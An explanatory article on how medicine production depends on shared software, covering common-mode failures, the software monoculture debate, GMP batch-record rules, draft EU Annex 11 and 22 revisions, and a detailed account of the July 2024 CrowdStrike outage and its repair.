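# How medicine supply depends on software, and what single bugs and AI control of software could do to it

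## Why one software error can stop many machines

Computers control much of the equipment that makes, tests, stores and delivers medicines. A small industrial computer keeps a fermentation tank at the right temperature, while other programs record each step of a batch and assign pallets to lorries. Many firms use the same software, so an error in one program can affect factories, wholesalers and hospitals that have little else in common. Whether the error can keep medicines from patients depends on what it does, how many machines share it, how long repair takes and how much people can do by hand in the meantime. The same factors affect whether an AI system with control over software could cut off supply, which is a newer worry.

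### What a bug does

A bug is a defect in a program that can make it crash, give a wrong result or let an intruder in. Reliability engineers use more precise terms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls the defect a fault, the bad state it produces inside the machine an error, and the point at which users stop getting correct service a failure. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant. It can stay dormant for years until a certain date, input or setting triggers it, and it will then produce an error in every copy of the program that meets the same condition.

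Suppose a program for printing vial labels has room for only a four-digit batch number. When the plant reaches batch 10,000, the program crashes. The vials are good, but the plant cannot ship them without labels, so production backs up until someone fixes the program or finds another way to print.

A wrong result can be harder to spot. Imagine a vaccine refrigerator with a controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches valves, motors or heaters. The controller's setpoint, the value it has to hold, is 5 °C. A technician fits a new sensor that reports in Fahrenheit, but the program reads the number as Celsius. When the refrigerator is at 5 °C, the sensor sends 41, so the controller runs the compressor until the sensor sends 5. The display then shows 5, as staff expect, but the vaccine is at minus 15 °C.

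Suppose a wholesaler's ordering website skips the password check whenever the password field is empty. Nobody leaves it empty for years, until an outsider does and gets an administrator's rights. Avizienis and colleagues call this kind of fault a vulnerability, meaning that it does harm only when something from outside uses it. An intruder who gets in this way may copy data, shut the system down or change its settings, so a vulnerability can lead to a crash or a wrong result.

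### Why computers fail together

Pumps mostly fail one at a time, because units of the same design still differ in their materials and use. A whole product line can have a design defect, but load and age tend to expose it at a different time in each unit, which gives engineers some warning. Software does not wear out, and its copies are identical. Manufacturers aim for identical copies because they behave consistently and are easier to debug and distribute, as Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) noted in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*. But every copy then has the same errors, and a method for breaking into one computer works on all others with the same configuration.

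Automatic updates can spread a fault quickly. When customers installed new versions by hand, the first to do so found the faults and the rest could wait. If a vendor updates everyone at once, nobody gets that warning. Published days after a faulty security update hit more than 8.5 million Windows computers, *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) recommends sending a change to 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then everyone. It also explains that a firm may skip these stages because they take engineers' time and, for complex, critical software, can take months. A staged release also leaves known security holes open for longer on the machines updated last.

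The damage a faulty program does depends on where it runs. When a word processor crashes, other programs usually keep running. Security programs often work in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Raghavan and Schneier see a commercial motive for such deep access, because suppliers of business software gain from becoming as integral to their customers' networks as possible.

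Administrators at large firms also use a device-management system, software that lets them configure, update or erase all the firm's computers remotely. This system can stop many computers even without a bug, because a mistaken command, or a valid one from someone with a stolen password, goes to every computer on the system's list.

### Common-mode and cascading failure

When several systems fail together because they share the same faulty part, engineers speak of a common-mode failure. Take ten plants that make the same medicine, each down on 1 per cent of days for reasons of its own. If the stoppages are independent, the probability that all ten are down on a given day is

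0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

If the ten plants failed independently, the average wait for a day when all of them stopped would be about 20 million times the age of the universe. But if they share one component, such as a login service, that fails on 0.1 per cent of days and stops every plant when it does, the probability of a total stoppage on any given day is at least 10⁻³, or about one day in three years.

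The change raises each plant's downtime only from 1 per cent of days to about 1.1 per cent, or from 3.7 days a year to 4.0. A manager with careful records of a single site would find nothing alarming.

Neither figure is a forecast. Real plants share power grids, weather and ingredient suppliers, so 10⁻²⁰ is far too low for any group of ten. A day without production may also harm no one if warehouses hold a month's stock. But when plants share a part, how often they all stop depends largely on how often that part fails, and better maintenance at each site makes little difference.

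A cascading failure spreads because one system needs another to work. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, describe such chains as upstream and downstream. An electricity substation is upstream of a water utility's pumps, which are upstream of the houses they supply. If the substation failed, even a house with its own generator would lose its water supply. Each additional dependency adds risk. A plant that needs ten outside services, each out on 0.1 per cent of days independently of the others, will be idle on about 1 per cent of days even if nothing inside it breaks.

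Stock helps against a cascade but may not help against a common-mode failure. If a factory that makes vial stoppers closes, its customers can keep working until they run out of stoppers. If the computers at ten of those customers' plants crash, the plants can't use the stoppers they have in stock.

A bug in a cloud service, meaning computing that firms rent over the internet, is both a common-mode failure for its direct customers and a cascading one for everybody who depends on those customers. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Microsoft, Amazon and Google together hold about two-thirds of the world cloud market. Chains of dependence also slow the repair, according to *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), because engineers may have to trace a fault through several services. The paper is mainly about insurance. An insurer can pay for one house fire because the other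 houses are not burning, but a cloud interruption can hit most of the policyholders at once. Insurers that model those losses as independent will set premiums too low.

Programs written by different people do not always fail independently either. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same missile-interception routine. In a million random tests, the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools over many steps with little human direction. Forty-eight versions, written by several companies' models in three programming languages, passed a screening test. In a million further tests, two or more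 versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared errors came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification that all the versions had to follow.

Variety still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues grouped the versions in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios had none. This was one small program, very different from factory software, but the result is relevant to how AI writes code. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that rival firms' products may come to share weaknesses if one or a few AI systems write most of the code, and that users could counter this by instructing the AI to vary its work. On the evidence so far, variety would help, but by less than the multiplication above implies.

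### The monoculture debate

In a software monoculture, very many computers run the same program and so share its bugs. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues made the best-known case against monoculture in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Windows then accounted for 94 per cent of consumer client software sold in the United States, so a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer, was very likely to reach another Windows machine. The Blaster worm, which began spreading a month before the paper appeared, infected more than 1.4 million systems, according to *Risks of Monoculture* in Communications of the ACM. Geer and colleagues argued that backup computers protect against random faults but not against attacks on a flaw they share with the main computers. They proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50 per cent of the installed base in a critical industry or in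 government.

The report's publisher, a computer industry association, had a stake in the conclusion because it had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case. After the report came out, Daniel Geer lost his job at a security consultancy for his part in it, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a debate in a computer security magazine, Dave Aucsmith replied on economic grounds. He argued that standard equipment is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and that a firm with several platforms has to develop its own applications for each. He pointed out that airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design defect grounding one type. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, added a security argument, although he had co-written the 2003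 report. He argued that one system locked down by experts is safer than two run by less expert staff. Defenders can also develop and distribute a patch (a correction to a program) quickly, and a patch for a standard system serves all its users. Computers with the same operating system also have different firewalls and antivirus programs, which is partly why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. In his view, a second operating system adds little security and gives intruders more flaws to exploit.

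Using a mix of software systems protects better against accidents than against attackers. In a message to a security mailing list, *Re: Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, Cowan (2003) granted that mixed systems help against random, independent faults. But he argued that an intelligent attacker can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of one, while the defender's costs also about double. A bad update is an accident, so it stops one vendor's customers and leaves the rest running. If that keeps half of a country's insulin plants working, the country is far better off than if they had all stopped.

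Aucsmith's airline comparison looks different from the passengers' side. Each airline can fly a single type of aircraft with little risk to the public, as long as the airlines don't all choose the same one. But no single firm has much reason to prevent that. The column in Communications of the ACM calls the result a tragedy of the commons, because everyone would gain from variety, but each buyer does better with the popular product, which is easy to get support for.

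A 50 per cent ceiling on a vendor's market share would not be enough either. The vendor behind the 2024 Windows outage held only 18.5 per cent of its market, according to The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage* objects that more vendors could mean more frequent and more troublesome faults. Faults may well become more frequent, but for medicine supply, several small stoppages at different times are easier to bear than one large one, because stock and rival producers can cover them.

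A cheaper way to vary software is to change each copy of a program automatically. Forrest and colleagues altered a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, so that it added random amounts of padding to the program's memory. A known attack on a Linux printing program then failed, and the loss of speed in their tests was negligible. In 2006 Microsoft announced code scrambling for Windows Vista. Such methods hamper intruders, who have to know where things are in memory, but they do not fix a design error such as a label field that is too short, because every scrambled copy has the same error.

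### Office computers and operational technology

The debate over monoculture was mostly about desktop machines and servers. Factories also have operational technology, computers that control physical equipment. The US standards agency NIST describes the typical differences between the two in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

| | Office computers | Operational technology |
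|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Delay to business | Loss of life, equipment or production |
| Restarting | Usually acceptable | Often unacceptable; owners plan stops days or weeks ahead |
| Updates | Prompt, often automatic | In stages, after thorough tests |
| Usual lifetime | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer |
| Support | Many suppliers | Often a single vendor |

An update that crashes office desktops overnight is unlikely to reach a factory controller whose owner tests every change first. But the same caution leaves known security flaws open. When the Slammer worm struck in 2003, the patch for the flaw it exploited was already six months old, and Geer and colleagues counted the operators of critical infrastructure among those who could not install patches casually.

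Isolation protected early control systems, which ran on special hardware with no outside connection. According to NIST, their owners have since adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols to connect the plant with the rest of the company and give staff remote access. An air gap, meaning no network connection, is no longer enough protection. Some data also leaves by unapproved routes. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. All but one organisation reported that staff used AI tools without permission, but the researchers found no such use in safety-critical systems.

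Problems can spread between office and plant in several ways. A control-room computer that runs Windows has the same Windows bugs as the computers in accounts. An intruder in the office network can reach the plant through the connection that engineers use for remote access, and an intruder in the plant can reach the office. The factory may also need something held on an office server. Several layers of software lie between a customer's order and a valve, and if the layer that holds the orders or batch records goes down, the plant may have to stop even though every controller works.

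## How much of medicine production is run by software

Manufacturers use computers in nearly every step of making a modern injectable medicine, but what happens when the software stops depends on the step. Often staff can continue on paper, or the work can wait. At a few steps, the manufacturer has to discard the batch. Published adoption figures mostly count the companies that use software, so they are little help in identifying which steps could continue without it.

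### The layers of factory software

The lowest layer consists of the controllers and supervisory software that shows operators what the equipment is doing and lets them change setpoints. The manufacturing execution system, one layer up, guides the factory through each production step and records it. Much of what it records goes into the electronic batch record, which shows how the plant made one batch. Staff review this record before the company may sell the batch. Planning software at the top handles orders, stock and purchases for the whole company. The laboratory and the warehouse have their own systems, which exchange data with the others.

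The lower layers can often run for a while without the upper ones. A controller that already has its setpoint can keep a tank at 30 °C without the planning software. At some plants, though, the controllers wait for the execution system to send each new instruction, so production halts at the end of the current step if that system goes down.

### One batch, from order to lorry

Manufacturers make insulin by growing genetically modified yeast or bacteria in steel tanks. The details differ between factories, but the main steps are much the same.

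The batch begins in the planning software, which compares orders with stock, schedules a tank and reserves ingredients. It also records whether the laboratory has approved each delivery, so that nobody uses an unapproved salt or sugar. If this software stops, batches already under way continue. Planners can schedule a few more with spreadsheets and phone calls, but managers will soon hesitate to start new ones if staff can't confirm which ingredients have passed their tests.

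To weigh an ingredient, an operator scans its barcode and puts the container on a scale, which sends the weight to the execution system. The software blocks the step if the ingredient is wrong or the weight is outside its limits. The scale works without the software, so a manual fallback (work by hand, on paper or by telephone) is realistic here. US rules normally require one person to do such a step and another to check it. According to FindLaw's copy of the federal rule, *§ 21.211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, automated equipment can replace one of the two if a person checks that it worked properly. When the equipment is down, the plant needs the second person again.

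Fermentation is much harder to run by hand. Controllers hold temperature, acidity and dissolved oxygen within narrow limits for days by adjusting cooling water, feed, stirrer speed and air flow, and a change to one often upsets another. If only the operators' screens fail, the controllers usually continue with their last setpoints. If the controllers fail and the air supply stops, a dense culture can use up its dissolved oxygen in about a minute. Technicians can open some valves by hand, but they can't balance all of these quantities for days. Cells that overheat or run out of oxygen may make less insulin or more impurities, and the manufacturer may have to discard the batch.

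The liquid then passes through purification columns, where controllers switch the flow when sensors detect the insulin. A stoppage between two columns may do no harm, because manufacturers test in advance how long the liquid can be kept in a chilled tank. If the stoppage lasts longer than that, the batch may be unusable.

People are the main source of microbes in a clean room, so sterile filling takes place behind barriers and operators touch as little as possible. Software sets the dose, rejects vials with badly fitted stoppers, and records air pressure and airborne particles. The line can usually restart after a stop of a few minutes. After a longer stop, the plant throws away the open vials and perhaps the remaining solution. Staff can fill small lots by hand, but a fast line fills hundreds of vials a minute.

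Samples go to the laboratory, where many instruments need a computer both to run a test and to turn the signal into a result. If those computers stop, the tests stop too. If only the central laboratory database is down, analysts can write their results on paper and have a colleague check them. The vials stay usable while they wait, provided the cold store's own controllers, a target for attackers in 2026, keep working. Any delay lengthens what is already the slowest part of the process. Testing and release take more than 70 per cent of manufacturing lead time, according to PharmaSource, an industry information service. The figure comes from MasterControl, which sells software meant to shorten the wait.

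After testing, qualified staff review the batch record and decide whether to release the batch. If the server holding the record has crashed, nobody can approve the batch, even if the vials have no defects.

Packing is harder to do without software. EU and US law requires a unique code on most packs of prescription medicine, and the manufacturer has to store the codes electronically so that others in the supply chain can check them. Handwritten codes would not meet these requirements, so the packing line stops if the numbering software fails. In an ordinary warehouse, staff can load lorries from printed lists without software. In a fully automated one, cranes place pallets on racks many metres high, and staff may be unable to reach the stock if the software that records its location is down.

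A site-wide failure, such as the one that halted production at the American drug maker Merck in 2017, affects every batch at whatever stage it has reached. Batches in the fermentation tanks and on the filling line are most at risk, while finished batches in the warehouse are only delayed.

### Why records matter as much as machines

A vial of insulin looks the same whether or not it is sterile, and the test for sterility uses it up. Suppose that one vial in a thousand is contaminated and the laboratory tests 20. The probability that it finds nothing wrong is

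0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98.

Tests on the finished product would miss the problem 49 times out of 50, so manufacturers also need evidence that each step went as planned. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules that medicine makers have to follow, requires them to keep that evidence.

The main US rules are in Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR. The eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* requires a record with complete information on the production and control of every batch. The record must identify who performed and who checked each significant step, according to FindLaw's *§ 21.211.188 Batch production and control records*. If a machine performed the step, the record names the person who checked it. Under the eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the quality control unit must review and approve all these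 records before the company releases or distributes the batch. Govinfo's 2011 edition of Part 211 also requires records of equipment cleaning, ingredients and labels, laboratory work, distribution and complaints.

The eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* allows manufacturers to use computers in making, packing and storing medicines if staff routinely check them under a written programme and record the checks. Part 11 of the same title sets the conditions for electronic records and signatures. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Requirements for Electronic Records Contained in 21 CFR 211* explains that software can itself be a record, and that the type of record depends on how the plant uses the software. For example, if a control program contains the approved recipe for a medicine, anyone who changes a setpoint in it may also be changing a master production record.

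If part of a batch's electronic record is missing, the company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy, but it doesn't always have to scrap the batch. Staff may be able to reconstruct the missing hour from a controller's own log or an operator's notes. If they can't show that the batch met its requirements, the company can't sell it, even if the vials are good. Femia (2005), who worked for a company that sold crash-resistant servers, described the rules as stricter than they are. In *Information Management Systems Enable Manufacturing Facilities to Ramp Up Productivity*, he wrote that US and European rules compel a company to scrap a batch if it can't document every step, and warned that a single break in the electronic record could cost it a batch worth a million dollars.

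Femia also described a large US drug maker's trial of electronic batch records on ordinary computer equipment, in which crashes, reboots and planned maintenance wiped out nearly all the benefits. Most industries at the time considered 97 to 98 per cent availability excellent, which means 7 to 11 days of downtime a year. He recommended 99.999 per cent, or about five minutes a year. Paper records have no such downtime, so a plant that replaces them with software gains speed and legibility but can then lose a batch when the computers go down.

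In the EU, the corresponding text is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), a five-page part of its GMP guide. It calls for a second check, by a person or by validated software, on critical data that staff enter by hand. When a company releases batches electronically, the system should allow only a Qualified Person, a specialist who is legally responsible for release, to certify them. Manufacturers should also have a documented and tested way to keep critical processes running during a breakdown, "e.g. a manual or alternative system". The earlier *Annex 11 Computerised systems* also called for alternative arrangements and gave product recalls as an example of when companies need information at short notice.

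For human medicines, Annex 11 is guidance on how to meet the law. The wording for makers of veterinary medicines has been stricter since 16 July 2026, when new EU regulations replaced "should" with "shall" in many places, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*. The regulations include an annex on computerised systems.

### The revision of the EU rules

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, are rewriting Annex 11. Consultation on their draft opened in July 2025, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4* (2025).

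PIC/S's draft *Annex 11* covers computer security in much more detail than the 2011 text. Manufacturers would have to divide their networks into segments, keep backups off the network that holds the original data, and disconnect systems that no longer receive security updates. They would normally review the log of changes to data before releasing a batch. These measures should make it harder for an intruder to move from office systems to plant systems, or to destroy both the data and its backups.

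But the draft's main text no longer mentions a manual alternative. It calls instead for a tested disaster recovery plan, with a target time for restoring operations where applicable. A plant that can restore its servers in two days meets a two-day target, but it may have no way to run a fermentation while they are down.

The provisions on updates also involve a trade-off. Under the draft, manufacturers should install security patches promptly, perhaps immediately for the most serious flaws, and antivirus software should update continuously. The draft also requires controlled procedures for any change to a system, and new tests after significant changes. But antivirus software that updates itself on every production computer can install a faulty update on all of them at once, and dividing the network into segments doesn't help much if every segment receives the update.

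By April 2026, reviewers had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 and expected to finish the detailed review over the summer, according to Sabine Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. The inspectors' work plan targets the fourth quarter of 2026 for the revised text, according to *EMA*, a GMP Publishing news item. The 2011 text applies until a new version takes effect, as the software vendor Scilife pointed out in mid-2026.

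The same consultation covered a draft of a new annex on AI, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, which applies to models that learn from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Scilife gives the example of a camera system that accepts or rejects each tablet. For these critical uses, the draft allows only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. It rules out large language models and other generative AI. Plants could use generative AI for less critical work if a trained person takes responsibility for the output. A permitted model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer first has to find out how well its staff did the job.

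The ban on generative AI may not last. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's (2026) summary of a February meeting with industry, and Paris reported that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies. The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July on whether safeguards could make generative AI models acceptable. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), one question for the experts was whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models whatever the safeguards and human oversight.

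Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that lifting the ban would change little, because the draft also requires test data that the model has never seen and an account of which features led to each result. Both are hard to provide for a language model whose training data nobody outside the vendor knows. The argument holds only if regulators keep those requirements when they relax the ban. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication of Annex 22 in early 2027, slightly later than the inspectors' work plan had aimed for.

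### What the adoption figures measure

A survey that PharmaSource ran with MasterControl in 2025–26 gives the most specific recent adoption figures. It covered just over 50 contract manufacturers (companies that make medicines for other firms) in North America, Europe and Asia. Of these, 27 per cent had integrated electronic batch records and 25 per cent used a manufacturing execution system. None reported full digital integration with its clients, although 92 per cent said clients now raise digital requirements in contract negotiations.

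MasterControl sells software for digital batch records, so it benefits if manufacturers think they are falling behind. The sample is also small. Even if the companies were a random selection, the margin of error on the 27 per cent would be about 12 percentage points either way. The survey counted companies rather than doses, and one large plant may make more doses than ten small ones, so the share of medicines with electronic records could be well above or below 27 per cent. The survey also left out drug companies that make their own products.

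The other 73 per cent may still use software to make medicines. For example, a controller might run a plant's fermentation tank while an operator copies the temperature from a screen onto a paper form every hour. A survey would list the plant as paper-based, but a bug in the controller could still ruin the batch. Femia described an industry like this in 2005, when computers collected data at individual machines while batch records were mostly on paper. Paper records do protect against a failure of record-keeping software.

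No single percentage can express how much of production computers control, because the answer depends on what one counts. A plant might have controllers on every machine, electronic records for half its steps and an execution system on one line out of five. Someone who wanted to know whether a bug could interrupt supply would do better to ask, for each medicine:

- which production steps can continue without which systems, and for how long
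- how many of the plants that make it use the same software
- how long the slowest of those plants would take to restore its systems
- how many weeks of stock lie between the factory and the patient.

Some of this information should already exist, because under the current Annex 11 European plants should have tested their fallback arrangements for critical systems and worked out how quickly they need to bring them into use. PharmaSource cites an estimate by Mordor Intelligence, a market research firm, that companies raised their safety stocks to 75 days in 2025. If that is right, an average product could withstand a stoppage of several weeks, but the average is little guide to how long the medicines with the smallest stocks would last.

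### Which plants could run by hand

An older tablet plant has the best chance of running without most of its software. Its main steps are weighing, blending, pressing, coating and packing, and much of the equipment is mechanical. Biologics, such as insulin, antibodies and many vaccines, are made with living cells and would be far harder to produce without software.

| | Older tablet plant | Biologics plant |
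|---|---|---|
| Material during a stoppage | Mostly dry powder or tablets, which can often wait for days or weeks | Living cells or protein solutions, which can spoil within minutes or days |
| Running the equipment | Staff can start mixers and presses with switches and weigh sample tablets | Staff can't hold temperature, acidity and oxygen steady together for days |
| Keeping records on paper | Manageable, since many such plants already do it | Thousands of entries for each batch |
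| Likely result of a week without software | Lower output | Lost batches, then no output |

Even the tablet plant would still depend partly on software. It would need computers for its laboratory instruments and serial numbers, and its active ingredient would come from a chemical factory that has its own controllers.

During a software outage, the paperwork alone could overwhelm a biologics plant. According to PharmaSource, which cites the consultancy McKinsey, a single biotech batch record can have 5,000 to 45,000 manual entries. At 30 seconds each, these would take between 42 and 375 hours to write, before anyone checked them. PharmaSource also cites a finding that people get only 91 per cent of manual entries right. At that rate, the longest records would contain about 4,000 errors each. It is implausible that reviewers would approve records with so many errors, so the figure may include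 trivial slips or come from simpler records. Even a much lower error rate would slow the release of every batch made during an outage.

Tablet production is also becoming harder to run by hand. In continuous manufacturing, powder flows through connected machines while sensors check it. PharmaSource reports that this method can cut production times from months to days and needs up to 70 per cent less space for equipment. But manual checks can't replace the sensors, and there is little material between steps to keep later machines running when an earlier one stops. PharmaSource adds that, under an international guideline, companies that have proved their sensors are reliable no longer need to hold finished batches for 30 days. That saves money, but it also leaves a month's less product in the supply chain.

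A plant's ability to work by hand depends as much on its staff as on its equipment. If it went digital ten years ago, its operators may never have filled in a paper batch record, and its old forms may describe a process that has since changed. The plant would then have to write new instructions, get the quality unit to approve them and train each shift during the outage. A company that rehearses working by hand once a year can do much of this in advance.

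## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American computer security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals, airlines, banks and emergency call centres lost systems they relied on, and many organisations had to work by hand without warning. The crashes were accidental, caused by a mismatch between two numbers, 20 and 21, in a program that CrowdStrike had released in February.

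### The missing 21st value

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to detect and block intruders. The company updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions, which contain new code, and between releases it sends out small data files that describe the latest methods of attack. The sensor compares activity on the computer with these descriptions. CrowdStrike sends out new data files several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024).

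Channel File 291, the file that set off the crashes, dealt with named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Intruders also use these pipes, and the July version of the file described ones seen in newly observed attacks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the bug to version 7.11 of the sensor, which introduced a new "template type". A template type is like a blank form. Developers choose its fields, and analysts later fill in a copy for each suspicious pattern they want the sensor to look for. If a field doesn't matter for a pattern, they can enter a wildcard, which matches anything.

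The new form's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This invented pseudocode shows why the mismatch did no harm at first. In it, `rule` is one completed form and `values` holds the data from the computer. Programmers usually count from 0, so the 21st item is number 20.

```
values = collect_values()        # fills 20 slots, numbered 0 to 19

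for i from 0 to 20:              # the form has 21 fields, numbered 0 to 20
    if rule[i] is not a wildcard:
        result[i] = compare(values[i], rule[i])
```

If field 20 contains a wildcard, the program skips it without reading `values[20]`. If the field contains anything else, the program tries to read `values[20]`, which doesn't exist.

CrowdStrike's tests missed the problem because none of them used the 21st field in a way that could trigger it. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there. The form also passed a stress test on 5 March, and the company released the first completed copy to customers the same day. Three more followed in April. All four copies had a wildcard in the 21st field and worked.

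On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. A program called the validator had already checked the file against the definition, and both had 21 fields, but it had not checked the file against the sensor code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the company's trust in the file to the March test, the validator and the earlier successful releases, none of which was evidence about the 21st field.

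When the sensor next received a notification about a named pipe, it read the memory just after the 20th value and treated the contents as an address. In the crash record that CrowdStrike published, that address didn't point to valid memory. The code guarded against an address of zero, the usual sign of an empty slot, but the leftover number wasn't zero, so the sensor tried to read from it.

If an ordinary program does this, Windows closes it and everything else keeps running. But this part of the sensor was a driver in the kernel, so the error stopped the whole computer. The driver also starts early when the computer starts, so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. A computer that still had the bad file could therefore crash again after every restart.

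One more line of code, to check that a value exists before reading it, would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike added that check on 25 July.

### One file for every customer

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages. Its own staff used each version first, then early adopters, then everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The data files went through none of these stages. Channel File 291 went to every Windows computer that was online and had sensor version 7.11, from February, or later. A hospital that deliberately ran one of the older versions in that range to avoid new bugs still got the new file at the same time as everyone else. Microsoft's certification tests didn't cover the file either, because they ran on each new sensor version with the data files current at the time.

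As CrowdStrike has pointed out, the file contained configuration data and was neither code nor a driver, but the data determined which part of the code ran, so it could trigger a bug in a program that had already passed its tests. A medicine factory could have the same gap if it tests every new version of a program but installs new data files without testing them.

CrowdStrike had reason to hurry, because a description of a new attack method is most useful before intruders have used it widely, and a week of tests would defeat the purpose. But each stage of a gradual release can be much shorter than a week. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, so it affected an average of nearly 110,000 computers a minute. If the company had first sent it to 1 per cent of those computers and then waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

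How long CrowdStrike should have waited before releasing the file more widely depends on how it would have learned of the crashes. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the night at ECU Health, the group of nine North Carolina hospitals where they work. The first reports of crashed computers came in at 1.30 am local time, 81 minutes after the release and three minutes after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file. A one-hour stage would have been too short if the company had relied on complaints from customers like ECU Health. To catch the fault within that hour, it would have needed to detect automatically that thousands of sensors had stopped reporting.

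Releasing an update in stages also works best for faults that appear quickly. A bug triggered by a certain date could pass through every stage and then stop all the computers on the same morning. And if the first stage consists of office laptops, it may not expose a fault that would affect the computer that runs a vial-filling line.

### Why less than 1 per cent did so much damage

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. It attributed the wide effects to the fact that many CrowdStrike customers run critical services. CrowdStrike had nearly 30,000 subscribers, according to Nadeau's IBM article *Recent CrowdStrike outage*. Home computers rarely have a product like Falcon, but a large hospital group may install one on almost every machine.

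ECU Health had about 14,500 computers and other devices and recorded 8,647 crashes, equivalent to about 60 per cent of them. If the world's 8.5 million crashes had fallen at random among all Windows computers, ECU Health would have lost fewer than 145, and staff could have used a computer at a nearby desk. With more than half of the machines down, the nearby computers had often crashed too.

The time of day also mattered. Computers that were off during those 78 minutes never received the file. It was night in the Americas, so many office computers there were off, while hospitals, airports and factories that work around the clock had theirs on. The hour also helped ECU Health, where so few people were working that part of the group of servers behind the electronic health record was idle and didn't crash. The record stayed available throughout, but Dennis and colleagues think it could have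 gone down at a busier time.

Even so, many staff couldn't open the record because their own computers had crashed. Hospital work often needs several systems at once. To read a scan, for example, a radiologist needs the scanner, the image archive and the patient's record, and losing any one of them causes a delay.

Digital Health Insights, a health technology publication, cites estimated losses of $5 billion to $10 billion for Fortune 500 companies and nearly $2 billion for health care. Such figures add up lost income and extra work, and are little help in judging whether anyone went without a medicine.

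### Repair by hand

Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that hadn't yet received it. A computer that crashes during start-up can't reliably download a correction, and neither its owner nor CrowdStrike can repair it remotely with software that needs Windows to be running.

Some machines recovered after a restart or two because they downloaded the corrected file before the sensor read the bad one. ECU Health asked its staff to restart their computers twice. If that didn't work, a technician had to go to the machine, start it in Safe Mode (a reduced form of Windows that loads few drivers), delete the bad file and restart. This wasn't possible on some computers, so technicians started them from a USB stick with a different operating system.

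Encryption added a step to repairs. Many firms use BitLocker, a Windows feature that encrypts the disk so that a thief can't read it, and the technician needs a 48-digit recovery key for each machine. *CrowdStrike Update Causing Windows Crashes* (2024), a newsletter from the security training organisation SANS, warned on the first day that BitLocker would probably complicate repairs. A firm that keeps its recovery keys on a Windows server with the same sensor may have to repair that server first.

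Suppose that every affected computer needed 15 minutes of somebody's time. The total would be

8,500,000 × 0.25 hours ≈ 2.1 million hours,

or more than 1,000 people working full-time for a year. The 15 minutes is an assumption. It would be generous for a technician going along a row of desks with a list of keys, and far too little for a computer in a locked building an hour's drive away.

ECU Health's experience suggests that the total is too high. Only 729 devices there needed hands-on repair, about 8 per cent of the 8,647 crashes. The hospitals also restored about 250 machines by reinstalling their software, which the 729 may or may not include. If the same share applied everywhere, technicians would have needed roughly 180,000 to 240,000 hours. But that share may be too low, because ECU Health counted crashes, so a machine that crashed twice could appear twice, and because other organisations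 may have had fewer computers that recovered on restarting. Together, the two calculations suggest a range of about 0.2 million to 2 million hours.

For a medicine factory, the order of repairs may matter more than the total repair time. If a plant had 400 crashed computers and four technicians, and each repair took 15 minutes, restoring them all would take 25 hours of work, but the first four would be running after 15 minutes. If those four run the screens for the fermentation tanks, the plant may save its batches. Without priorities set in advance, the technicians may start with the computers of whoever phones first.

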